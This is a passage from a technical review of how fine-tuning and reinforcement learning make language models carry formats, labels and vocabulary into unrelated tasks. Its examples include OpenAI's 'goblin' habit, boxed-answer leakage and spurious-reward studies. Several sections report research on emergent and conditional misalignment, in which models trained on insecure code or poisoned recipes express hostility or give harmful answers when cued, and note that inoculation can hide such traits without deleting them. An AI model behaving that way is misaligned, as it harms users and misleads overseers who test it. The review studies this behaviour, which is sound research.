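An alternative explanation is that the main weights may have had little left to learn in the second stage, so they changed less and the model forgot less. The soft prompt alone reached 91.34% on RTE, so it had already learned nearly the whole task as well as the format.

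The translation results are evidence against this account. After French fine-tuning with the two-stage method, with the soft prompt removed, the model's score rose from 3.97 to 15.52 for translation into German and from 1.82 to 18.54 for Romanian. The main weights had evidently learned a great deal about translation without the model defaulting to French. Fine-tuning on RTE likewise raised accuracy on CB from 46.43% to 66.07% without the prompt.

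However, the separation was incomplete. The French-tuned model scored only 1.49 on XSum, against 6.41 before fine-tuning, and some translation scores fell after RTE training. Using LoRA instead of a soft prompt in the first stage worked much less well, with a German score below 2 after French fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested no model above 15 billion parameters and do not guarantee how much of the format a soft prompt will absorb.

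### Class labels in place of summaries

Label leakage also occurs in more familiar models. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on sentiment, paraphrase and entailment datasets, using 2,000 examples of each for this comparison. They then gave the models prompts containing solved examples and asked them to summarise articles and to write questions for given answers. Most outputs were class labels, and scores for overlap with reference texts were almost zero.

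The prompts may have been part of the cause. Yang and colleagues had begun the prompts for every task with the same three hash signs, so a model could have treated a summarisation request as another sentiment question. When they repeated the tests with prompts that had different openings, the sentiment-tuned model produced usable summaries but still failed to write questions. A shared opening can therefore trigger the wrong format, though it was not the only trigger here.

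*Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024) found large but less complete damage. Sun and Dredze fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, on up to 6,000 examples per task. After classification training, scores on text-generation tasks fell by 61.4% on average. The final version of Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern. They report scores but did not count how often labels appeared in the outputs, so the 61.4% drop also includes any summaries that were worse but contained no labels.

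Both papers find that the reverse order does much less harm. In Sun and Dredze's experiments, fine-tuning on generation changed classification scores by only 0.3% on average. They suggest that classification is a special case of generation, so a model that learns to write summaries can still write a label.

The scoring method could explain the apparent asymmetry more simply. Like HellaSwag, both teams' classification tests compared only the probabilities of permitted answers, so a model that would have responded to a sentiment question with a full summary could still get a perfect score. Sun and Dredze also note that their base models classified no better than chance, so fine-tuning could hardly have lowered their scores. The asymmetry is therefore weak evidence that generation training causes no format leakage.

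Solved examples in the training prompts did not help mT5 in the two-stage experiments, as the table above shows. Yang and colleagues found that such examples reduced the problem in classification-tuned Llama-2 models but somewhat lowered accuracy on the classification task itself. It is unclear why the results differ, since the models, prompts and training settings were all different.

### Language and capital letters in a chat model

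These models were either base models or fairly small by current standards, but the same carryover can occur in a modern chat model that has already learned to follow many kinds of instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose solutions they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capital letters in general conversation unrelated to mathematics.

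In a second experiment, half of the mathematics solutions were in Spanish and half in French. The fine-tuned model answered general prompts in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%, close to the proportions in the training data. It had learned to answer in one of the two languages, but not to do so only for mathematics. The training data could not have taught it that restriction, since all the prompts were mathematics problems.

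In Li and Lee's experiment, by contrast, almost all answers to English prompts were still in English after continued pretraining on Chinese. Their training text was all in Chinese, whereas Tan and colleagues' examples pair a prompt in one language with an answer in another, which directly trains a model to switch languages. This difference probably matters more than the amount of data.

Tan and colleagues' remedy resembles the soft prompt but uses ordinary words. They fine-tuned a model on Spanish responses in capitals, placing an instruction such as "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, and left the instruction out afterwards. The model then answered in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model dropped the capitals but often still answered in Spanish. Probably, as with the soft prompt, the instruction already makes the trait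 it describes likely during training, so the loss does little to make that trait the default.

Tan and colleagues tested this explanation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They taught the model that a persona called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish, then used the personas in the training instruction. These instructions worked only after the model had learned the associations. This fits the failure of the random soft prompt, which also elicited no format.

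The separation again had a drawback in GPT-4.1, where the instruction about Spanish also weakened the learning of capitals. This did not happen in Qwen. It is also uncertain whether a removable prompt gets rid of a habit or only ties it to the prompt. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) used a learned, removable token, much like a very short soft prompt, to absorb harmful traits. They concluded that the traits were hidden rather than deleted.

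### The right form for the wrong question

Format specialization is easy to see when the answer is "True" or a block of capitals. But content from a training task can also appear in an answer whose format is suitable. *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in a model that takes images and text.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on ImageWikiQA fell from 53.35% to 42.95% after it was fine-tuned on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The fine-tuning questions asked what each picture showed and offered four names. ImageWikiQA also uses ImageNet pictures but asks for outside knowledge, such as where an animal lives. Accuracy fell even though both sets of questions had the same output format, a letter chosen from four options.

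To find out why, Li and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each question with the name of the object in the picture. For example, a question about a bird's habitat would now include the bird's name as an option. The original model's accuracy fell from about 53% to 42%. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 5.55%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and it chose the object's name much more often because it was still answering the question from its training phase.

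A test that checks only the form of the output would miss this kind of leakage, in which the task itself carries over. A simple program can flag a model that answers a multiple-choice question with box coordinates. Here every reply was a valid letter, and the habit was visible only because of the added option.

Li and colleagues found that reducing the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ cut the performance loss on new questions about new kinds of image from 33.6 percentage points to 1.5, but performance on ImageWikiQA fell by 10 points even at the lower rate. One of the paper's tables appears to contradict the ImageWikiQA result by listing a gain of 1.06 points for new questions about familiar images. The column is probably mislabelled, because the same gain appears elsewhere as the result for familiar questions about new images. Mixing general instruction data into the fine-tuning set largely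 restored performance on ImageWikiQA.

The cause in this case seems to be that the training questions never varied, so a model could ignore them and still give the right answer. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion about text. They argue that fixed instruction templates cause much of the apparent failure of supervised fine-tuning to generalise, because they let a model keep using the meaning it learned in training when an instruction changes. In their experiments, more varied prompts removed this shortcut without harming performance on the original task.

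### Captions that describe writing on blank objects

A format carried over from another dataset sometimes brings false content with it. In *Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models*, He, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained BLIP2, a model that describes images, on a sequence of datasets. The first, Flickr30k, has ordinary photo captions. The second, TextCaps, has captions that include words visible in the picture, such as those on a sign or a bottle. The third, VQA v2, has short answers to questions.

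After the TextCaps phase, the model tended to describe objects in Flickr30k pictures as having a certain word on them, even when the objects had no writing. After the VQA v2 phase, its captions became terser. Apart from these details, He and colleagues judged its descriptions roughly correct.

The terse captions are clearly format leakage. The invented writing is harder to classify. The model had learned a sentence pattern with a slot for a word, and it filled the slot even when the picture contained no words. Someone who checked only the facts would call this a hallucination and have no reason to suspect the training order.

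The published example uses a single test image, so it doesn't show how often the leakage occurs. The drop in scores suggests that the change was widespread. The Flickr30k captioning score fell from 99.27 after its own phase to about 55.7 after TextCaps, although both datasets consist of captions. In a different sequence of four datasets, a model that had first learned many tasks together forgot much less than BLIP2, with a final Flickr30k score of 79.91 against 33.43. He and colleagues suspect that BLIP2 forgot more because it had not yet learned to follow instructions and only fitted one dataset after another.

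### Code and subject vocabulary

There is less evidence of domain leakage after supervised fine-tuning, partly because research on narrow training has concentrated on a different effect, often called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code can become broadly misaligned, for example by expressing hostility to humans when answering unrelated questions. The usual misalignment score rates how harmful an answer is, so a harmless Python function in reply to a question about dinner would not raise it. Measuring code leakage would require counting how often these models answer ordinary questions with a program.

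Misalignment can also carry over without the training topic. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions about art, music and literature, with answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. These models also gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The carryover was closer to an attitude than to a subject, since an answer can be hostile without mentioning art, music or literature.

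Misalignment can also fall while the narrow behaviour learned in training remains. When Tan and colleagues put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples and removed it afterwards, misalignment fell sharply, but the models kept behaviours such as writing insecure code when the task called for code. A low misalignment score is therefore not evidence that a model has stopped producing code in the wrong context.

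Counting subject words is a more direct approach. Porwal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on questions and answers about Lamini, a software library. They listed the most distinctive words in the dataset, then removed those also found in a vocabulary drawn from Wikipedia and news text. The listed words the model used most included "lamini", "llamaindex" and "hyperparameters".

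The fine-tuned model used 2.36 of these specialised words per answer, against 1.58 in the reference answers. This difference is weak evidence that the model overused them. Technical vocabulary belonged in the answers, since the questions were all about Lamini and most of them closely resembled questions in the training set. The model's answers were also almost twice as long as the reference answers, averaging 86.1 words against 47.6, and had fewer specialised words per hundred words, about 2.7 against 3.3.

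The lengths even suggest that the model had not fully adopted the format of its training data. None of the reference answers in the test set had more than 123 words, but 18.4% of the model's answers did. The extra length could have carried over from the chat model, though Porwal and colleagues do not report how long its answers were before fine-tuning. Their example of an over-long answer fits this explanation. After correctly saying that users can fine-tune Lamini's models on their own data, the model added general advice about computing power and large datasets, which a chat model could have given without training on Lamini's data.

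## How reinforcement learning spreads habits and revives old formats

In supervised fine-tuning, a leaked word or format comes from the training answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so a habit can spread only if it already appears in some of them and the training favours it, on purpose or by accident.

### How a reward on some prompts affects the others

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the algorithm compares their rewards. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, give the score of an answer with reward R, its advantage, as

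$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}(\text{group rewards})}{\text{std}(\text{group rewards})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Suppose two of eight answers contain the word "goblin" and receive a reward of 1, while the other six receive 0. The advantages are about +1.73 and −0.58. They would be the same with rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. If the answers are otherwise equally good, a slightly higher reward for using a word therefore reinforces it as strongly as a much higher reward would.

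The update changes weights that every prompt uses. For a small step of size η on an answer y to prompt x, the log-probability of some other text w after an unrelated prompt x′ changes by roughly

$$\Delta \log p(w \mid x') \approx \eta\, A\; \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)\cdot \nabla_\theta \log p(w \mid x')$$

The product is large when both gradients point in similar directions. Correct answers to different questions usually have little in common, but a favourite word or answer format can be the same across questions. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found this contrast in a toy environment where every answer is a two-digit string. Correct answers to different prompts had almost no coherence with one another (+0.03 on the paper's measure), unlike a leaked string shared by all prompts.

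Reinforcement learning on one kind of task can also change how a model reasons on another. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning, and tested it on hard mathematics. During reinforcement learning, passages that tried out a tentative idea fell from 2.0 to 0.6 per mathematics answer, and passages that abandoned an approach fell from 0.41 to 0.08. Calculation passages rose from 4.6 to 8.1. This carryover was not a regression, because the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 23% to 29%.

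### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward for one optional ChatGPT personality changed the vocabulary of the company's models in general. The personality, "Nerdy", had a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that called for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Training rewarded answers that suited this personality.

The investigation began in November 2025, when users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to count those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

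A larger rise with GPT-5.4 led to another analysis, which linked the creatures to the Nerdy personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. This difference alone does not show that the reward was responsible, because a prompt for playful language might produce some mentions of goblins in any model.

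OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

That explained the goblins under Nerdy but not those in other conversations, so the researchers tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Although the reward applied only with the prompt, mentions without it rose by nearly the same proportion. Equal relative growth adds the same amount to the word's log-probability in both settings, which a change in shared weights could produce. The word can still be much more common in one setting than in the other. If both rates double, for example, one might go from 10% to 20% and the other from 0.1% to 0.2%.

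A search of the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overrepresented, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which answers written during reinforcement learning became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit of mentioning these creatures in the next round.

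OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered out training data containing creature words. Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped once the personality was gone. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although it never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had without that personality. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added a prompt instruction against mentioning them, which suppresses the habit without changing the weights.

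This is mild domain leakage, since the rest of the answer is normal. OpenAI gives no absolute rates and reports no training run without the Nerdy reward, so the main evidence for direct transfer is the parallel rise. The increase in GPT-5.5 could have come from the reward, the recycled data or both.

### Format errors after training on code

The goblins left the form of the answer intact. Li, Pan and colleagues report a case where the form itself suffered. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model and one already tuned to follow instructions, on about 12,000 programming problems. A program that passed its tests earned a reward of 1, any other answer earned 0, and format earned nothing. These are the percentages of correct answers on other tasks before and after 240 steps:

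| Test | Base, before | Base, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 56.40 | 50.80 | 69.00 | 72.00 |
| CountDown (arithmetic puzzles) | 1.05 | 0.04 | 24.35 | 22.59 |
| AIME24 (harder competition mathematics) | 10.00 | 6.67 | 13.33 | 16.67 |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 17.86 | 13.85 | 10.14 | 17.57 |
| Zebra (logic grids) | 0.27 | 31.24 | 31.50 | 32.14 |

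After examining the base model's outputs, Li, Pan and colleagues suggest that the rigid structure of the code data made its answers to other tasks inconsistent in format, so that the scoring program often failed to find them. They do not count these errors. Some of the drops are also small. On AIME24, which has 30 questions, the base model went from three correct answers to two. Its Zebra score, however, rose from 0.27%. Such a low starting score suggests that the model rarely gave a readable answer to these puzzles, so the same training may have repaired one format while it damaged others.

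Another experiment in the paper shows how much a model can depend on the template used in training. The researchers trained the instruction-tuned model on Knights and Knaves puzzles with a fixed template that asked for the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. The trained model solved 73.2% of MATH500 with that template but 1.8% with Qwen's usual template, which asks for a boxed answer. The weights were the same in both tests, so the model still had the mathematical knowledge. The paper gives no score for the model with Qwen's template before this training, so it is unclear how much of the failure the training caused.

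### Boxed answers that override the request

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, tested for format leakage more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics with prompts and rewards that called for the final answer in a box (a LaTeX command that frames it). They then asked for the answer after four hash signs instead. The original model had followed this request 95.45% of the time. After five training runs with different random seeds, the trained models followed it 60.1%, 25.6%, 98.0%, 59.5% and 21.1% of the time. In the four runs where this rate fell, almost all the answers that ignored the request contained a box.

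When a scoring program searched the whole response, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the trained format matched the requested one (a difference of 0.2 percentage points on average). The forgetting was therefore superficial, and it was not inevitable. Models trained on the hash format still gave boxed answers on request at least 99.55% of the time, and OLMo-2-7B showed less than one point of interference between JSON and XML.

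A model could still box its answers after being trained on the hash format. On harder problems, one hash-trained model gave the correct value in a box and a wrong value after the hash signs in 67 of 500 responses. In one of these responses, the model derived −50 but then reported 50.

Boxes also appear outside mathematics. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) tested released models from before and after reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics, using multiple-choice questions on general subjects. Among answers that a flexible program could read, the share with a box rose from 26.6% to 58.3%. Half the prompts requested a box, so this is not a leakage rate. On four pairs of 7B models, public scoring programs reported an average gain of 22.5 points, while the flexible program found a gain of 4.0, so 82% of the reported gain came from the format. On a pair of 32B models trained with a different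 recipe, the format accounted for 2.1% of the reported gain.

Models seem to learn format early in reinforcement learning, as they do in supervised fine-tuning. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked internal features of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and found that training mainly strengthened those for layout, such as step breaks and answer delimiters. About 86% of the strengthening occurred in the first 50 training steps. When they artificially added these features to the model from before reinforcement learning, the share of answers in the wrapper learned in training rose from 9% to 60%, compared with 53% for the trained model.

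### The same mathematics questions, two training methods

These cases do not show whether reinforcement learning changes a model more or less than supervised fine-tuning does. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two by training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics questions. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger model wrote the solutions, with or without long visible reasoning, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers.

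Reinforcement learning gave the best average on mathematics, 53.8% against 49.8% for long solutions, 32.3% for short ones and 27.7% for the base model. The difference was much larger on tasks that need little reasoning:

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned, long solutions | Fine-tuned, short solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
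| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| Average | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

HaluEval normally asks for a yes or a no, so scores of 2% or 3% are far below chance and suggest that the scorer could not parse the answers. The base model's 35.7% is also below chance, so some of the gain from reinforcement learning may be better formatting, as in Lyu's experiments. Nobody has re-scored these outputs to check.

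Huan and colleagues also measured how far each method had moved the model's token probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of probabilities. If p_i is the trained model's probability for token i at some point in a text, and q_i is the base model's, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence of a trained model from its base model is zero when both assign the same token probabilities. If there are two candidate tokens and training moves their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.22. On IFEval, it was 0.283 after fine-tuning on short solutions and 0.019 after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, the values were 0.372 and 0.084.

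Token rank shift compares only the order in which the two models rank candidate tokens. The trained model generates an answer, and the base model ranks its vocabulary at each position in that answer. If the trained model's top-ranked token is twelfth in the base model's ranking, the shift at that position is 11. The average shift was 10.6 for fine-tuning on short solutions and 0.98 for reinforcement learning.

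Huan and colleagues counted the shifted tokens in two examples. In a word problem about the weights of imaginary creatures, 390 tokens shifted after supervised fine-tuning and 15 after reinforcement learning. In a resignation email whose title had to be in double angle brackets, the counts were 158 and 14. In the email, the tokens that shifted after supervised fine-tuning included "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which are typical of long mathematical reasoning but out of place in a resignation letter. Those that shifted after reinforcement learning included the required angle brackets. The counts are totals, so a longer answer has more chances to contain shifted tokens.

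A small KL divergence, like a small change in perplexity, does not rule out visible leakage. If training raises the chance that an answer opens with a block of code from 0.1% to 5% and changes nothing else, the KL divergence at the first token is about 0.15. Averaged over 100 tokens, it is 0.0015, less than a tenth of the value for reinforcement learning on IFEval, even though one answer in twenty now opens with code. A large divergence may reflect new synonyms or a better response to the prompt. Neither perplexity nor KL divergence shows what kind of text has become more likely.

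The comparison also does not separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the text's source. The fine-tuned models learned another model's style, while the model trained with reinforcement learning learned from its own outputs. Some remedies for leakage make use of this difference.

### One format from the pretraining mix

Reinforcement learning can also revive a format from much earlier training. One of the small models trained by Zhao and colleagues switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's Python solutions. This can happen when one style is right somewhat more often than another, so that each update raises its odds. For example, if a style starts at 28% of outputs against a rival's 62%, and each update multiplies its odds against that rival by 1.1, it will have about 98% of their combined share after 50 updates.

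Reinforcement learning does not always settle on the most accurate style. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 data in pretraining, the model still started with much the same mixture of styles. Reinforcement learning then settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 style, although solutions in the TinyGSM style were initially more accurate. Final accuracy was lower than with the original amount, and it fell further near the end of training.

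The format that emerged from reinforcement learning also depended on model size. A model with 150 million weights converged on TinyGSM's code format, while one with a billion weights, pretrained on the same data, shifted toward solutions in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning even standardized details that didn't affect correctness. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM had used two kinds of quotation mark around the descriptions in its programs, and it settled on one during this training.

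Many developers subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from the starting model. With a penalty ten times as strong, the model still shifted towards code but kept some solutions in ordinary language, and its accuracy on a single attempt was about the same.

### More Python under random rewards

A format can spread even when the reward does not depend on the answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including a random one decided by a coin toss. Accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose by 29.1 percentage points with the true reward, 24.1 with a reward for matching wrong answers, 21.4 with the random reward and 13.8 with a reward for any boxed answer.

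Before this training, 65.0% of the model's solutions contained Python code, although the model could not run it and instead wrote out what it expected the program to print. Under most of the rewards, the share of solutions with code reached about 90% within 15 steps. Under random rewards it rose more slowly, to as much as 95.6%. The true reward also increased the share at first, but then solutions in ordinary language improved and code became less common. By step 150, 47% of the answers contained code with the true reward and 93% with the reward for boxes.

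Writing code was a useful habit for this model. Its solutions were right 60.9% of the time when they included Python and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for solutions without Python, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall accuracy.) The general model Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its solutions, but these were right only 39.9% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the rest. Training it with the true reward reduced its use of code, and the switch to ordinary language accounted for 93.9% of its gain in accuracy.

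Random rewards should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues first offered an explanation as a hypothesis and, in a revision of February 2026, made it a main finding. GRPO limits how much an update can profit from changing a token's probability. If r is the new probability divided by the old one, the algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right]$$

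With ε = 0.2, the training objective gives no benefit for raising a token's probability from 0.1 to beyond 0.12, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. The clip also restricts decreases, but Shao and colleagues argue that the net effect favours what the model was already likely to write. Without clipping, code did not become more frequent in the same way over 650 steps, though those runs varied a good deal by chance.

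Later work disputes how much this explains, and a 2026 review, *Checking the Checkers*, considers the debate open. One rival explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found steady improvement only with correct rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its own training questions, from the collection Shao and colleagues also used, do not overlap with Qwen's listed training sources. That answers the concern about the training questions, but not whether the model had seen the test. A third position in the review is that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that strong models from other families also improve.

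The dispute is mostly about accuracy. Memorising the test could inflate the model's scores without explaining why Python became more common. Memorisation and code use may still be connected, since Shao and colleagues noticed that the model stopped using code when they retold familiar problems with a different story. Code use also does not always grow. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that, on logic puzzles, true rewards made code less frequent in Qwen2.5-7B's answers, while random rewards and rewards for format had no significant effect.

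## Why a model produces the wrong kind of text

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for these failures. A model may turn whatever its training examples have in common into a general habit. It may tie the trained behaviour to prompts that look like the training prompts. It may keep an old skill but activate a different one. Or the new training may overwrite the weights that the old skill depends on. More than one explanation can apply to the same model, but they predict different results when researchers change the training data, the prompt or the model's internal calculations.

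### A habit with no stated limits

Suppose every example in a fine-tuning set is about baking. A model can lower its loss by learning when baking is relevant, or by making baking words more likely everywhere. Both fit the data, because no example penalises baking words in unrelated text. If the second route causes baking words to appear in the wrong context, a trace of the training subject should be present while the model processes unrelated text, and adding unrelated examples to the training set should shrink that trace.

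Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found both effects. At each token, every layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which later layers use to predict the next token. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. They then averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each position j:

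$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right]$$

To translate this difference into words, they inserted it into a prompt made of repeated words and recorded which words the model predicted next. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training subject. They also scaled up the difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary prompts. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks and doubling returns.

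The tests covered 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Researchers had trained them on narrow material, such as invented facts about cake baking or bad medical advice. An agent built on GPT-5 received the activation results, could send five prompts to the original and tuned models, and had to identify the purpose of the training. It identified at least the broad aim for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation results did so for only 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts.

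Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because a model whose training examples all share a subject can reduce its loss by representing that subject constantly. To test this, they replaced the part of the tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference with the original model's values. Loss on the training documents rose in all three models tested, so the constant signal had been useful there. Loss on ordinary text fell in two models and rose slightly in the third, about as much as when the researchers replaced unrelated directions. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the traces substantially, and broad chat training left little or no trace.

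The experiment shows that narrow training pushes a model's activations towards the training subject even in contexts where it is irrelevant, but not how often the subject leaks into the output. The joke turned into investment advice only after the researchers amplified the difference in activations, and the agent with 50 prompts usually failed to identify the training subject from the model's ordinary answers.

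A much simpler network shows how the push can reach unrelated prompts. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, represent each fact as a key (what the question is about) and a value (the answer). Every key combines a component μ common to all facts with a component e_i of its own:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

When the network trains only on new facts, the internal state h_a of an old fact moves at a rate of approximately

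$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_{\text{new}}$$

where the last term is now the average error signal from the new facts. Errors that differ from fact to fact largely cancel in this average, while errors that agree add up. When all the new answers came from one half of the vocabulary, every old fact moved towards that half, and recall of old answers in the other half collapsed. When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, forgetting was only gradual. By analogy, a training set of Python files should push in one direction however varied the programs are, because they are all Python.

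On its own, this explanation predicts that further training will shift a model's output in much the same way for every prompt. That fits badly with Li and Lee's chat model, which still answered English prompts in English after training on a billion tokens of Chinese. A well-trained model already distinguishes between contexts, and further training can attach a new behaviour to only some of them, even when the new data does not require that restriction.

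### Prompts that resemble the training data

If fine-tuning attaches the trained behaviour to cues in the prompt, leakage should increase as prompts more closely resemble the training data. The three hash signs in Yang and colleagues' experiments were one such cue. Studies of emergent misalignment provide better controlled evidence, although they show the spread of a harmful attitude rather than a format.

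In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard test questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When the researchers added an instruction to write the answer inside a Python string, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. The rate rose with the share of insecure code, so the instruction alone did not cause the misalignment.

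The cue can also be a topic. In another mixture, 20% of the examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of prompts about being bored on a fishing trip and to none about being bored on a road trip. Later training may not remove the link between the cue and the behavior. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of harmless chat could pass the standard test and still give misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues.

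Two other papers separate the effects of format, topic and task. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of training prompts, but not their content, could greatly change how strongly misalignment spread. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the task mattered more than the topic. Models trained to be bad tutors in one subject were also bad tutors in others, but misalignment fell sharply when the task changed, even between similar subjects. If output formats spread in the same way, a model trained to classify film reviews should carry its labels into other classification tasks more readily than into essays about films. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

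These results also suggest why mixed training data may confine a habit to certain prompts without removing it. With insecure code alone, "always behave like this" and "behave like this when the prompt looks like code" fit the data equally well. Ordinary chat examples contradict the first rule but not the second. Mixing one part chat with nine parts code was enough to eliminate the habit on the standard test, and about the same proportion weakened the traces in Minder and colleagues' models. Minder and colleagues tested only on unrelated text, so they could not have detected a habit that had come to depend on a cue.

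Cues in the prompt cannot explain every case. Ganguli's models continued an opening about the history of artificial intelligence with code, even though the opening did not resemble a source file. Yang and colleagues' sentiment model still failed to write questions when the prompts no longer began the same way as its training data.

### The old skill remains but another is active

A model that gives a label instead of a summary may still be able to summarise. If so, information that identifies the right task should get it to summarise again without further training.

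Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this idea by changing activations. A function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, inside a model. Finding one takes three steps:

1. Give the model many prompts with correctly solved examples of the task, and record the average output of each attention head (a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones).
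2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that the model usually fails. Replace the output of one head at a time with its recorded average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Take the ten heads with the largest effect and add up their average outputs.

The sum, called the function vector, is the same for every question in the task, so it can indicate which task to perform but not the answer to a particular question.

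The researchers divide a model's performance into choosing a task θ and carrying it out:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_\theta P(y \mid x, \theta)\,P(\theta \mid x)$$

Suppose a model treats a request for a summary as a summarising task 95% of the time, and 60% of the summaries it writes are acceptable. It therefore succeeds on 57% of requests. If further training cuts the 95% to 5% while 60% of its summaries are still acceptable, it succeeds on 3% of requests. On a benchmark, the model would appear to have lost almost all of its ability to summarise.

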